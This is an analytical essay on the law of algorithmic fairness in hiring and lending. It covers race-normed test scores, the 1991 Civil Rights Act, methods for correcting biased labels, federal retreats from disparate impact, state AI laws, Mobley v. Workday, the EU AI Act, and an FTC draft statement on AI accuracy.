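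In the 1980s, many state employment offices reported results on a general aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group, so a Black and a white applicant with the same reported result could have different raw scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended this form of compensation by forbidding employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so employers must drop a test that excludes a group without good reason and may not repair it by changing that group's scores.

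### Applying both rules to the three methods

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has a cutoff of 0.8 and wants everyone with the credential to pass. It could train on a better label, such as job performance. It could reweight the panel's decisions by group and then remove the group column. Or it could keep the original scores and lower the cutoff for group B. Each method lets all 1,000 credentialed applicants through, but the methods use group membership at different points.

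| Method | Group used in training | Group used in the decision | Score and cutoff, A | Score and cutoff, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better label | No | No | 1.0, cutoff 0.8 | 1.0, cutoff 0.8 |
| Reweighted data, group column removed | Yes | No | 0.82, cutoff 0.8 | 0.82, cutoff 0.8 |
| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes | 1.0, cutoff 0.8 | 0.6, cutoff 0.48 |

A better label is the safest of the three options. It applies one definition of a good employee to everybody, and it can strengthen the employer's defence against a disparate-impact claim because job performance is plainly job-related. An employer can also correct the old labels with a neutral rule. Counting everyone with the credential as qualified would change 200 labels, all in group B, but it would also have changed the label of any A applicant with the credential whom the panel had rejected. Changing only B rejections to "hired" would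 affect the same 200 labels but be much harder to defend. After *Ricci*, an employer does better to choose its label before it scores anyone than to discard a set of results because it dislikes the racial totals.

Group thresholds are at the other extreme. The 1991 act forbids test cutoffs that differ by group, such as 0.8 for group A and 0.48 for group B, and it has no exception for a test whose scores are wrong. An employer might argue that a program for reading applications is not a "test", but it would then face an ordinary disparate-treatment claim. The original scores would also be legally vulnerable, because a predictor that gives 1.0 to one applicant and 0.6 to another with the same credential is using group membership against one of them.

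Scholars disagree about reweighting, in which engineers use group membership to decide how much each past case should count, although the finished predictor applies one formula and one cutoff to everyone. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent treats such race-aware design as needing a justification, and looks for one in the rules that have allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers. Pauline Kim disputes that starting point in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that building a predictor involves many choices, and that taking race into account in some of them does not discriminate against white people, so those choices need no special defence. One such choice is checking whether a label is less reliable for one group.

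A technical objection applies to both positions. Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), studied methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the final decision. They found that when other features partly reveal the group, such methods can learn to favour people who resemble its typical members. In the hiring example, a predictor that rewarded living in the South of the city would help the 50 credentialed A applicants who live there but not the 50 credentialed B applicants who live in the North. The program would not use group membership in its decisions, but it would still compensate by postcode, less precisely than group thresholds would.

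Kim's view seems stronger when the engineers have evidence that particular labels are wrong, because the weights are then meant to improve accuracy. It is weaker when they choose weights to reach a target share of hires, since an A applicant could fairly call that a quota applied at an earlier step. American courts have not settled the question, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions makes any defence based on affirmative action riskier than it was when Bent wrote.

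### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine treats unequal results as evidence of discrimination even where nobody intended any, and so pushes organisations to adopt race-based policies to even out the results. That danger is real for an employer that fears a lawsuit and quietly adjusts its numbers, but much smaller for one that responds by finding a training label that measures job performance.

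According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account, the order told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement, drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements based on the doctrine. But a president can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 text and private applicants can still sue under it. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion challenges the constitutionality of the long-standing official reading of those rules, and could do more damage if courts adopt it.

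Lending law has changed further. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating but does not explicitly mention disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the act no longer covers disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that it rejected roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

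The same rule also restricts compensation that lenders want to offer. Special purpose credit programs let a lender design loans openly for a disadvantaged group. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports new prohibitions and restrictions on programs that for-profit lenders offer or take part in. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income borrowers, concludes that the rule practically eliminates the programs for those lenders. A bank that worries about the effects of redlining therefore has less reason to change a neutral lending policy and less freedom to design loans specifically for the excluded group.

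Opponents have asked the federal court for the District of Columbia to vacate the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret such statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The rule does not change other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact.

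### What the states require

Many states have their own disparate-impact rules, which neither the order nor the credit rule removes. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. The postcode ban would apply to the version of the hiring predictor that fills all its places from the North. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026. It stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

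Colorado went furthest, then retreated. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies that built or used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included disparate impact. The law allowed one kind of compensation by excluding from that definition systems used only to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law forced developers to discriminate, in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (PPC Land, 2026). On April 27 a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it.

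Colorado's legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law requires that people be told when a program helps make decisions about them, and it gives them rights in response. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land's timeline, the April court order also covers amending legislation, so the new law may not be enforceable on its first day.

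### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these rules is Derek Mobley's private lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications. Mobley sued after companies using the software rejected him more than a hundred times. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed against Workday itself. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a later ruling that claims under California law can stay in the case because Workday has its headquarters there.

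The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

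One of Workday's arguments concerns the plaintiffs' expert, who did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. A disparate-impact claim depends on comparing groups, so a vendor that never records group membership makes such a claim harder to prove, whether or not its software discriminates. Judge Lin has not ruled on any of these arguments and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The dispute so far is about who may sue together and whom the software scored, and no court has yet examined the labels Workday's systems learned from.

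### The European approach

European law also separates direct from indirect discrimination and restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an individual man show why he should get the job. A fixed lower cutoff for group B resembles the Bremen rule because it applies regardless of individual circumstances.

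The EU, unlike the United States, orders developers to look for bias. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loops of predictive policing. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The act does not name a fairness criterion, so a developer that finds a 20-point gap between two groups still has to decide how much of it is unjust.

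Such checks can require data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, which European privacy law generally forbids organisations to process. Article 10 makes an exception for finding and correcting bias when strictly necessary. The developer must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception lets an auditor use real group membership instead of guessing it from postcodes, but it doesn't permit an employer to use the same data to decide whom to hire.

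These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit predictors. Their text also extends the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems but keeps the strict necessity test. Existing discrimination law applies to these systems in the meantime.

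### Is undisclosed compensation a deception?

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission raised a different kind of objection to compensation, based on consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply this ban to companies that steer an AI system away from what its users expect. Both of the agency's commissioners voted to publish the draft.

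As the law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning, companies market AI systems as giving the best answers they reasonably can, so consumers expect accuracy unless told otherwise. A company therefore misleads them if it deliberately trains a system towards another aim without telling them. One of the commission's examples is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct "what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Honest errors don't count as deception. A company can also escape liability by giving clear and lasting notice that its system puts another aim first, but a notice in small print is not enough.

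Under the draft, companies cannot use pressure from a state as an excuse. The commission names Colorado's law as one that pushes companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact. It argues in its announcement (FTC, 2026) that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The commission acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law, according to PPC Land, but believes the new version raises many of the same concerns.

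This is a sharp change for the commission. In April 2024 it joined the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which listed datasets that "incorporate historical bias" among the possible sources of unlawful discrimination. Two years later it was mainly worried about developers who correct for that bias.

To show that consumers trust AI, the commission relied on a news report of research by the AI company Anthropic, in which over 90% of users did not check the answers. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) points out that the study could track only 11 of 24 relevant habits and would have missed checks made outside the conversation, such as showing a draft to a colleague. It also cites a 2026 poll in which 76% of Americans trusted AI hardly ever or only some of the time. This weakens the commission's case but doesn't defeat it, because people who expect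 an AI system to make mistakes may still assume that nobody has deliberately biased its answers.

Other critics dispute the idea that a system is accurate until a developer alters it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that no language model is useful until its developer has trained it on people's preferences, so there is no "unaltered" version. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in medical diagnosis, where the right answer is known, but find it less clear when AI evaluates job applications.

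The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, objects that rejecting an applicant is conduct, not speech. A law against discriminatory hiring governs how an employer acts and does not force anyone to state a falsehood. The ACLU also doubts that the commission can override state laws in this way, since courts decide such conflicts case by case and do not simply accept an agency's view. The draft would bind nobody, because it only states how the commission reads an existing law.

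Some groups that dislike state AI laws also opposed the policy statement. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the commission's concern about a patchwork of state rules but rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free-speech problems and urges the commission to show restraint. Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

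### When the label was never true

The commission's theory depends on what the prediction measures before it is corrected. In the hiring example, the blind predictor's score of 0.8 is the chance that the old panel would hire someone with the credential. A vendor would misdescribe the score by selling it as the chance that the person can do the job.

Suppose that ten of 20 rejected B applicants succeed in a trial, which suggests that about 100 of the 200 rejected were able. If everyone the panel hired was also able, then 900 of the 1,000 people were able, and the score should be 0.9. Engineers who correct the labels to reach that score are moving the predictor away from its training data and towards what the employer was told it was buying. The commission judges distortion by what users reasonably expect, so by its own test this correction is not a distortion.

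Removing bias makes a system more accurate when the labels are wrong and the correction is about the right size. Critics such as the National Consumer Law Center, which claims that removing bias "makes systems more accurate, not less", make this point too broadly. If the panel had been fair, raising the score to 1.0 would have misled the employer into thinking that 200 people could do a job they couldn't do. The claim fails more plainly for the bank with accurate repayment records, where relabelling defaults would produce a repayment forecast of 90% for a group of whom only 80% will repay. The commission's "historical injustices" example fits this case well.

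The bank could address the injustice without falsifying its forecast. It could keep the 80% figure and openly decide to accept more risk on some loans, which is roughly what a special purpose credit program does. But the federal government restricted those programs for commercial lenders less than three months before it warned developers against secretly correcting for history, so its policy was aimed at more than hidden corrections.

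Language models raise both kinds of case. In 2018, women led 5% of the largest American companies, and a system that gave a higher figure would be wrong. But there is no single correct share of women for generated pictures of chief executives, so a developer that chooses one is not suppressing a fact. Hiring falls between these cases. The chat models that favour Black or female candidates over others with identical résumés may be what the commission has in mind, because their developers have not told employers about the preference. The name-swapping experiments did not measure how those candidates would perform, so they cannot show whether the preference also makes the predictions less accurate.

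Disclosure would help in all of these cases, but it does not make every correction lawful. An employer that announced a lower cutoff for group B would satisfy the commission but give group A applicants the evidence for a lawsuit under the 1991 act. The draft's demand for disclosure is also one-sided, because it applies to a vendor that corrects the panel's labels but apparently not to one that trains on the uncorrected labels and sells the result as a measure of suitability. Section 5 already forbids false claims about what a product can do, and the ACLU has asked the commission to investigate the consulting firm Aon over its marketing of employment assessments. A vendor that knows its "suitability" score predicts only a panel's approval could face the same complaint.
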